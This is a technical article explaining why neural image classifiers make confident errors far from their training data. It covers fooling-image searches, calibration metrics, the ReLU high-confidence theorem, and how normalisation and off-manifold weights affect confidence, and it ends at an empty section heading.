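# Why neural classifiers make confident errors far from their training data: boundary smoothness, weakly correlated features, and the effect of smoothing

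## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs: the problem and its terms

A neural classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's parameters until it gives high probability to the correct class for a large set of labelled examples. The trained classifier returns probabilities for any input, even one unrelated to every class on the list. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, such as an unseen class, another dataset or noise. For some OOD inputs, classifiers give one class a probability close to 1. This matters because people use the probability to decide when to distrust the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis system that should pass a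 case to a doctor when its confidence is low, which only helps if its confidence does drop on hard cases.

### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave the best-known early demonstration. It used two standard networks of the day: LeNet, which classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For each network, an evolutionary search stored the highest-scoring image found so far for every class. The search repeatedly picked a stored image at random, mutated it and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaced the stored one. The search selected images only by the network's scores, so they did not have to look like anything recognizable.

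They encoded images in two ways. With direct encoding, each pixel starts as random noise and mutates independently, and the results look like television static. With indirect encoding, a small auxiliary network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetric, repeating patterns. On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the patterns reached a median of 88.11%, close to the figure for natural photographs. The static reached a median of only 21.59% after four times as many generations as the patterns, although it passed 99% for 45 classes.

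The patterns shared some features with the classes the network assigned them. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that a classifier only has to divide up the space of inputs, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region the training examples fill. This would explain how a point deep inside that region can get high confidence while lying far from every example.

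LeNet and AlexNet are old networks, so the effect might not occur in newer ones. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the ImageNet experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a later convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer from 2020). They also added a cruder search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image and changes one colour channel of one random pixel at a time, keeping each change only if it raises the target class's probability. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 target classes. A query is one run of the network on one candidate image.

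| Search (queries per class) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns (2,000) | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Patterns (50,000) | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Static (8,000) | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Static (50,000) | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF (50,000) | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The static rows change the interpretation of the 2014 result. AlexNet's median for static was low because the search was short. With about six times as many queries, it rose from 25.9% to 99.9%. SPOOF reached its figures by changing between 1.25% and 3.62% of the pixels, so those images are mostly black.

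Retraining on the fooling images as an extra class has had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the cycle of fooling and retraining through 15 generations of MNIST networks without benefit, but on ImageNet a single round cut the median confidence for patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. In Gupta and colleagues' test, AlexNet's median for patterns fell only to 84.0%, and SPOOF, with a larger query budget, still exceeded 97% on all three networks. But the two results are hard to compare, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network on the enlarged dataset.

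All of these images came from a search for high confidence. They show that confident regions exist far from anything natural and that a simple search finds them easily, but not how often an unfamiliar input that nobody optimised will land in one.

### Logits, softmax and the decision boundary

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

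$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

A classifier might assign logits of 3, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and horse. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the confidence. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling every logit, to 6, 2 and 0, keeps the ranking but raises the confidence to 0.980. Anything that widens the gaps between logits therefore raises confidence, even if it carries no information about the class.

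The lowest possible confidence is $1/K$, which occurs when all logits are equal. With 1,000 classes, that minimum is 0.1%, so even the "unsuccessful" 21.59% for static was more than 200 times the minimum.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. Confidence there cannot exceed one half. For confidence to reach 99%, the highest logit must exceed every other by at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$.

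### Calibration, mean confidence and AUROC

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

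In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that deep networks of the time were overconfident even on ordinary test images. A 110-layer ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older five-layer LeNet was close to calibrated on the same data. Part of their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

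That finding is now dated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy, had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. The paper also tested the models under distribution shift, using pictures of the same classes that were corrupted, for example by blur, or came from harder collections. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, which can happen even when confidence falls, if accuracy falls faster. The older models became extremely overconfident. The newer ones became closer to calibrated or slightly overconfident, except ConvNeXt, which stayed underconfident throughout.

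A classifier is calibrated only relative to a distribution of inputs. A network can be perfectly calibrated on photographs of animals and still assign 99.99% confidence to a class when given static, because its calibration was averaged only over the photographs. If an input belongs to none of the network's classes, every answer is wrong, so there is no accuracy for the confidence to match.

Researchers use two other measures for such inputs. Mean maximal confidence is the average confidence over a set of inputs, and it should be low on an OOD set. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar images get confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and three OOD images get 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60. The OOD image has the lower confidence in six of the nine possible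 pairs, so the AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A network can have a good AUROC and a bad mean confidence on OOD images, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the images, not on its level. If every familiar image gets a confidence of 0.999 and every OOD image gets 0.99, the AUROC is 100%. A cut-off between those two values would separate the images correctly, but anyone who read the 0.99 as a probability would be badly misled.

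### Overlapping classes and missing data

There are two reasons to be unsure about an input. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, which more training data would not settle. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. A digit classifier given a photograph of a shirt has this problem because it has no data on shirts, even though the photograph is not ambiguous between digits.

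Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that a softmax layer in isolation can learn to express ambiguity but has no such way to register missing data. This follows from the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p$ for each example, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. If people labelled 60 of 100 near-identical scrawls as 1 and the other 40 as 7, the average loss on them is $-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of a 1. This is lowest at $p = 0.6$, so training pulls the output towards the proportion labelled 1. The loss has no term for shirts, so the output for a shirt depends on parameters fitted only to digits, and may be 0.1 or 0.999. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", because the probabilities must sum to one over the digits.

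A classifier models $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$, but its loss does not require it to model $p(x)$, how likely the input is. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of $p(x)$ might help discount confident answers on improbable inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, were less hopeful, citing reports that such generative models can also be highly confident about inputs from outside the data they model.

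The loss doesn't constrain a trained network's confidence on shirts, so none of this proves that the confidence must be high.

### What "far from the data" can mean

Training images fill very little of the space of possible images. Even when Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, there were still $2^{81}$ possible patterns, almost none of them digits. The training data are usually pictured as lying on or near a lower-dimensional set, called the training manifold. An off-manifold direction is one along which the training data do not vary. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the training set contains no evidence about how a grey corner should affect the scores.

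With that picture in hand, "far" has at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing them.

Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 for almost every familiar input that is scaled up without limit, for example by multiplying every pixel by 10, then by 1,000. A ReLU network is built from units that output $\max(0,t)$, which makes it linear within each of finitely many regions of input space. Real images have a maximum pixel brightness, so scaling soon produces inputs that are not valid images, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

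Even a small step in an off-manifold direction, such as adding a faint grey to the corners of an image, can take an input outside the region covered by the training data. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that the classifier gets them wrong, may involve such steps, though the definition does not require it.

The input can also be a natural image of an unfamiliar kind, such as the shirt. Its pixel values are ordinary and it has edges and textures like any photograph, but its content belongs to no training class. Pearce and colleagues explicitly use "far" in this sense when they argue that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. Their claim doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two concern different inputs.

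Fooling images do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Their pixels stay within the valid range, they are usually far from any photograph, and they are found by optimisation. Applying evidence about them to shirts or grey corners therefore requires further argument.

### What "smooth" can mean

The word "smooth" has a similar problem. It may describe how slowly the scores change. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between two logits at input $x$. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

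$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A small $L$ limits how quickly confidence can build up. If $L$ bounds the slope for every pair of classes, an input with 99% confidence must lie at least $4.6/L$ from the decision boundary, because that confidence needs a lead of 4.6. But $L$ limits only the change per unit of distance, so the lead can still grow without bound far from the boundary, as a straight line with a gentle slope does.

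"Smooth" can also mean that the boundary has low curvature, so it bends little as one moves along it. Curvature doesn't determine the slope of the scores, and logits can climb steeply on either side of a perfectly flat boundary.

In work on adversarial examples, smoothness often means that the predicted class is the same for every $x'$ in a ball around $x$, where $\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$. Adversarial training aims for this by training the network on the worst change to each example within such a radius. The condition constrains the predicted class but not the margin, so confidence may vary widely inside the ball. It places no constraint on predictions outside the ball.

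Multiplying all the logits by ten shows that the three senses of smoothness differ. The boundary and its curvature stay the same, and every ball keeps its label, but the Lipschitz constant grows tenfold. Confidence for the cat from the earlier example rises from 84% to above 99.9999%. A network can therefore be smooth in two of these senses and still reach near-certainty almost as soon as an input crosses the boundary.

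### The two proposed causes

One proposed cause of confident errors is a lack of smoothness. The training data leave the scores and the boundary unconstrained in many directions, and along those directions the logits can change so steeply that a small change to the input brings the predicted probability of a class close to 1. The other proposed cause is reliance on weakly correlated features, which are input properties that agree with the label only slightly more often than chance. Together, these features can produce a large logit on an input that has nothing a person would recognise the class by. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) makes a related claim about unstable cues, giving the example of a model that misclassifies vehicles because it relies on image noise instead of their shape.

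## Why confidence grows with distance in piecewise linear networks

A linear classifier has a perfectly flat decision boundary, and its confidence still tends to 1 as inputs move away from that boundary. Take two classes, A and B, and let $r$ be the distance from the centre of B's training examples, measured straight towards A. Suppose A's logit exceeds B's by

$$g(r) = 0.5r - 1.$$

With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|g|})$. The boundary lies at $r = 2$, where the confidence is 50%. At $r = 10$ the gap $g$ is 4 and the confidence is 98.2%. At $r = 20$ the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. If all the training examples lie between $r = 0$ and $r = 6$, confidence on them never exceeds 88.1%, so the classifier is more confident at every point beyond $r = 6$ than on any training example.

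This classifier is smooth both in its boundary, which has no curvature, and in its logit gap, which changes by only 0.5 per unit of distance. Halving that slope would move the distance at which confidence reaches 99.99% from $r = 20$ to $r = 40$, but confidence would still approach 100% farther out. A smooth boundary alone therefore doesn't prevent confident errors far from the training data.

This growth in confidence is sometimes correct. If the two classes form Gaussian clouds that differ only in their centres, the true log-odds are linear in the input, and a point far out on A's side almost certainly belongs to A. But the classifier extrapolates linearly whether or not the data have that form.

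### How a ReLU network divides up the input space

Far enough from the origin, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier along any fixed direction. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum $t$ of its inputs plus an offset. If $t$ is positive, the unit is on and passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, every layer is a linear map plus a constant, and so is the whole network. The logits are then

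$$f(z) = Vz + a,$$

where the matrix $V$ has one row per class and the vector $a$ has one offset per class.

The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region. Each hidden unit's on-off condition limits the region to one side of a flat surface, so the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so there are finitely many regions, and some must extend to infinity. Hein and colleagues point out that networks with convolutions, residual connections, and average or max pooling also have this structure.

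A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show it. Let the logit gap between A and B be

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 1.5\max(0,x-4) - 7.$$

Below $x = 0$ both units are off and the gap is constant at $-7$. Between 0 and 4 only the first unit is on, and the gap is $2x - 7$, which crosses zero at $x = 3.5$. Above 4 both units are on and the gap is $0.5x - 1$, the same as for the earlier linear classifier. A network with more bends near its data is also linear beyond its last bend.

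### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues turns this into a general result. Let a ReLU network have regions $Q_1, \dots, Q_R$, with logits $V^l x + a^l$ on region $Q_l$, and suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

and $p_k(\alpha x)$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. "Almost every" means that the exceptions fill no volume.

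The proof follows the ray of points $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot return to a region it has left. The number of regions is finite, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ is the product of row $k$ of $V$ with $x$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope. Two classes can tie for the largest slope only if $x$ lies on a particular flat surface, because their rows differ, and such surfaces have no volume. The probability of $k^*$ is

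$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k^*} e^{-\alpha (s_{k^*} - s_l) + a_l - a_{k^*}}}.$$

Every difference $s_{k^*} - s_l$ is positive, so every exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability tends to 1.

A small difference in slope is enough to produce high confidence far along a ray. Suppose three classes have slopes of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 and offsets of 0, 3 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the second class has the highest logit, 3.25. The first class ties with it at $\alpha = 60$, where both logits are 18, and leads from then on. At $\alpha = 200$ the logits are 60, 53 and 21, and the first class has a probability of 99.9%. Far enough along the ray, the slopes alone determine which class is predicted.

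The condition on the rows excludes regions where two classes' logits change identically, which keeps the gap between them fixed. The one-input network above has such a region below $x = 0$, where its confidence stays at 99.9% rather than tending to 1, so breaking the condition does not guarantee low confidence. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break the condition in every region that extends to infinity, but they know of no way to enforce the condition during training.

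The proof does not depend on training, so it applies to random weights as well as trained ones. It does not establish how large $\alpha$ must be or whether class $k$ is a sensible answer.

### Why temperature scaling cannot undo the growth

Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. $T$ is usually chosen to make the classifier well calibrated on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and lowers confidence.

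For the linear classifier above, a temperature of $T = 5$ reduces the gap to $(0.5r - 1)/5$. Confidence then reaches 98.2% at $r = 42$ instead of 10, and 99.99% at $r = 92$ instead of 20. Any fixed temperature above 1 increases the distance needed to reach a given confidence, but confidence still approaches 1. A temperature that rose with distance from the data could prevent this growth, but it would need a measure of that distance, which the logits do not provide.

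Hein and colleagues note that letting the classifier abstain when its confidence is below some threshold also fails, because far enough from the training data, its confidence exceeds any threshold below 1.

### How far out the growth takes effect

Hein and colleagues measured the distance for ordinarily trained networks: a LeNet on MNIST, and ResNets on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). For each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest factor $\alpha \ge 1$ by which they could multiply the image so that the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The scaled images mostly had pixel values above the valid maximum. In a second test, they lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum and counted the images on which the network's confidence was still above 95%.

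| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share above 95% after projection | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The factors are modest, even though the theorem concerns the limit at infinity. They also come from networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce overconfidence. Training the networks to be uncertain on noise raised the median factor on three of the four datasets, but confidence still grew with distance.

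If a pixel starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 8.1 pushes it past the maximum 88% of the time, and multiplying it by 28.1 does so 96% of the time. For every dataset except MNIST, the typical projected image is therefore mostly white with scattered darker pixels. It no longer lies on the ray the theorem describes, so the network's high confidence on it is an experimental finding that the theorem does not imply. Like the fooling images, these mostly white images provide little evidence about how the network behaves on a photograph of a shirt.

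Having finitely many regions guarantees only that a network eventually becomes linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect this sooner. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network in an idealised setting, with infinitely many hidden units and infinitesimal training steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to distance. In experiments with ordinary networks, they fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the pattern held across different depths, widths and learning rates.

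These networks were trained with squared error to predict a number, so the rate may not hold for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. If logits behave the same way, their trend at the edge of the data continues outward with little change.

Linear extrapolation is correct in some cases. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network recovers a linear target function everywhere if it has enough training data covering every direction from the origin. Networks that learned quadratic, cosine or square-root functions extrapolated them badly. Even with a linear target, the errors grew when one input was constant throughout the training data, as the black corner pixels are in MNIST.

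### Classifiers whose confidence falls with distance

A classifier need not behave like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an input by how close it is to the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Each example contributes a weight $w_{kl}$ to class $k$, and the contribution fades with distance at a rate set by $\gamma$. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero and therefore close to each other.

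Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, $K$ the number of classes, and $W$ the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{kl} - w_{jl}|$ over all pairs of classes $k$ and $j$. If

$$r_{\min}^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{W}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right),$$

then every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. The proof takes one step. No exponential exceeds $e^{-\gamma r_{\min}^2}$, so no two logits can differ by more than $W e^{-\gamma r_{\min}^2}$, and the condition makes that at most $\ln(1 + K\epsilon)$.

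With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $W = 100$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is 2.64 units from the nearest training example. Making the weights ten times larger increases that distance only to 3.04. The choice of $\gamma$ matters more, because a network whose scores fall too quickly with distance will also have low confidence on ordinary test images that lie between its training examples. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

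Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared the two kinds of behaviour by testing six methods on artificial data with two classes and two inputs. Four methods used ReLU networks: an ensemble that averages separately trained networks, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout (which averages over random deletions of hidden units), and evidential deep learning (which outputs a distribution over class probabilities). The other two were a Gaussian process, which returns to its starting assumptions far from the data, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the distribution of inputs in each class. Each method gave an estimated class probability and, as its uncertainty, the standard deviation of that probability.

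Most of the training data lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the dataset. One set of test points lay 80 to 120 units out, and another lay 700 to 1,000 units out. On both sets, most of the ReLU methods gave one class a probability of about 1, with an uncertainty of about 0. Evidential learning was noisier on one dataset, averaging around 0.9. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty, regardless of how much training data it had. The mixture also gave about 0.5 with the smallest training set, but its probability rose towards 1 as the training data increased. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect this rise is a numerical error.

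The networks' near-certain answers could be right. In one of the two datasets, the distance of a point from the centre followed a gamma distribution with shape 3 in both classes, and with scale 2 in one class and 4 in the other. Dividing the two densities gives log-odds of $r/4 - 2.08$ in favour of the wider class. These log-odds grow linearly with $r$, and at $r = 100$ the wider class is nearly certain. Consistent with this, Grefsrud and colleagues found that the networks matched the true proportions almost perfectly in the outer part of this dataset, although the networks gave no sign that they were extrapolating.

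A further test removed this coincidence by drawing both classes from the same distribution, so that the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. For distant points, the probabilities from the ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout varied greatly with direction and training settings. Evidential learning could give 0.5, but with an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process also stayed near 0.5, but its uncertainty shrank towards zero as the amount of data increased. Only the mixture gave both 0.5 and a high uncertainty. These are small, two-dimensional problems, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond them.

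### Inputs with no upper limit

Some inputs, such as dates, have no maximum value, unlike pixel brightness. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and the date. They trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans from 2016 to 2025, so the test dates were well outside the training range even when the scans looked ordinary.

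They extend the theorem to cases where only some of the inputs grow. If the scan is held fixed, its contribution to the first layer is a constant that acts as an extra offset. The result is a ReLU network whose only input is the date, and the theorem applies to it. The argument needs a slightly stronger condition than they state. The classes' logits must have different slopes with respect to the date itself. A network that ignored the date would satisfy the original condition, but its confidence would not change as the date increased.

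Hoffmann and Klein report that on simulated and real data the limiting behaviour already appears a few years beyond the training period, and that treating the last layer's weights as uncertain reduces it. The theorem applies more directly here than in image classification, because the input has no upper limit and patients' dates move steadily further from the training data.

### Which networks the limit covers

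The theorem covers only piecewise linear networks, and many current networks are not piecewise linear. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that people often overstate both the theorem and the result on linear extrapolation. One reason is that the theorem describes what a ReLU architecture can represent, while Xu and colleagues describe what training converges to. The two results agree for ReLU networks, but neither automatically covers the smooth activation functions that transformers use.

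The most common of these is GELU, a rounded version of ReLU that approaches zero for large negative inputs and a straight line for large positive ones. Replacing ReLU with GELU does not remove the growth. Rocha and colleagues trained GELU networks to fit $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3 and found growth in both directions in 14 of 15 cases. One network with 64 units returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$. The output grows in both directions, even though each unit flattens in one, because some units have positive input weights and others have negative ones, so each direction has its own set of units that keep growing.

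Bounded activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, keep the logits from growing without limit because each hidden unit's output has a maximum. But the logits can still level off far from a sensible value. A sigmoid network fitted to $x^2$ data levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its training range was 9. When Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, uncertainty far from the data sometimes rose without any loss of accuracy, but not consistently across datasets or amounts of data.

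Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation layers. They exclude classifiers partly because softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. This justifies excluding classifiers from a claim about the size of prediction errors, but not from one about confidence, since a growing logit gap pushes the probability towards 1. They also cite *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), which analyses networks with and without normalisation, for cases in which outputs on unfamiliar inputs drift towards a constant instead of growing.

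The theorem still applies to networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50, though some other kinds of normalisation are exceptions. Batch normalisation rescales each unit using a mean and variance estimated during training. These values are fixed once training ends, so the operation is then a linear map plus a constant.

Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each input, across the units of a layer. Unit values of 1, 2 and 3 become $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22, and so do values of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. Scaling up the input therefore stops having much effect once the values reaching the normalisation are large. If the normalised layer has $n$ units, its output vector has a length of at most $\sqrt{n}$. When a final linear layer follows directly, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ obeys

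$$|z_k - z_l| \le \sqrt{n}\,\|w_k - w_l\| + |b_k - b_l|,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and offsets, including any rescaling the network learned as part of the normalisation. The bound holds for every input, however distant. It requires that all the information pass through the normalisation, because a connection that bypassed it could carry the growth around it.

The bound depends on the final weights, which are known only after training. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data. For infinitely wide, fully connected networks without layer normalisation, some training sets make the average output over random initialisations grow without limit with distance from the data. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for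 every training set. In the paper's tests on ordinary two-layer networks, outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data without normalisation, but soon levelled off with it.

They also tested whether levelling off improves predictions. They trained networks on smaller proteins to predict a structural property, then tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in this property among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a network without it. All of the networks did about equally well on the smaller proteins.

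The guarantee assumes squared error, whereas classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound covers all the weights that minimise the training loss, so their result depends on which of those weights training reaches. Under squared error, the training targets fix how large the outputs should be. Cross-entropy sets no such size for examples that the network already classifies correctly, so the bound can keep rising during training.

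A fixed ceiling on the gap between logits can still be high enough to allow near-certainty. ViT-B/16, the transformer in Gupta and colleagues' fooling experiments, applies layer normalisation to 768 units just before its final layer. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors had a length of only 1, the gap between their logits could reach 27.7. With 1,000 classes, a lead of about 16.1 over every other class is enough for 99.99% confidence. In the fooling experiments, ViT-B/16 reached near-certainty on mostly black images.

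## Steep and irregular boundaries in directions the training data leave open

Adding faint grey to the corners of a handwritten digit moves the image only a short distance, so it can change the predicted class only if the scores change quickly in that direction. A classifier can be accurate on every ordinary digit and still have such steep directions.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show how ordinary training produces this steepness. They study a ReLU network with $m$ hidden units and two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$:

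$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|N(x)|})$. Each $u_i$ is set at random to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and then held fixed. Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$. Their entries start as independent Gaussian values with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of input values.

All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$, and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions orthogonal to it. In this setting those are the off-manifold directions. The loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-yN(x)})$, and its gradient with respect to $w_i$ is

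$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{y}{1+e^{yN(x)}}\; u_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0]\; x.$$

Everything in front of the final $x$ is a single number, so each training step adds some multiple of a training input to $w_i$, or a sum of such multiples. After any number of steps,

$$w_i^{\text{final}} = w_i^{\text{initial}} + \sum_j c_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Every $x_j$ lies in $P$, so the sum does too, and the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$ keeps its random initial value.

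Suppose images have three pixels and the third is always black, with value 0. A unit that starts with weights $(0.2, -0.1, 0.5)$ might finish training with $(1.4, -0.9, 0.5)$. The third weight has no effect on any training image, so the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero and it stays at 0.5. If someone then brightens the third pixel, how strongly the unit responds depends on this weight, which was drawn at random before training.

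This step of the argument also holds for the first layer of a deeper fully connected network, because the later layers affect only the number that multiplies $x$. But it assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, can move weights out of the subspace unless the off-manifold directions are individual pixels, as in the example.

### How steep the scores become

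At an input $x_0$ in $P$, the gradient of $N$ with respect to the input is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ hidden units that are on. Its off-manifold part is a sum of $k$ random vectors, each with $\ell$ coordinates of variance $1/(md)$. The squared length of that sum is therefore about $k\ell/(md)$. Theorem 4.1 of Melamed and colleagues guarantees half of this: with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights,

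$$\left\| \Pi_{P^\perp} \nabla N(x_0) \right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the off-manifold part.

Suppose the inputs have 784 values, like MNIST images, the data fill only 32 dimensions, and half the units are on. The typical off-manifold slope is then 0.69 per unit of distance, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.49. If the slope stayed at 0.69, an input with $N(x_0) = 3$, or 95% confidence, would reach the boundary after a step of 4.3 in the steepest off-manifold direction. By comparison, the whole input has a length of about 28 if each value has a size of about 1.

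The slope may not stay constant, because units switch on and off along the way. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by choosing a particular direction. To flip a positive prediction, it adds up the off-manifold parts of the weights for all units with negative $u_i$ and subtracts those for all units with positive $u_i$. Moving that way strengthens the units that count against the prediction without strengthening those that support it. The direction does not depend on the input, so for each predicted class a single pattern can flip every input in the subspace. The step needed is at most

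$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of units that are on and count against the prediction.

The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, which at $d = 784$ allows at most three hidden units. Even then, for $N(x_0) = 3$, the guaranteed step is longer than the input. The result becomes informative only in much higher dimensions, because input length grows like $\sqrt{d}$ while the outputs of examples near the boundary grow far more slowly. Melamed and colleagues call the condition on $\ell$ a limitation of their proof technique.

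Their experiments suggest the effect does not need such extreme proportions. They trained all the layers of networks with 100 units per layer on seven points along a line in the plane. The decision boundary passed close to the line with both two and five layers.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

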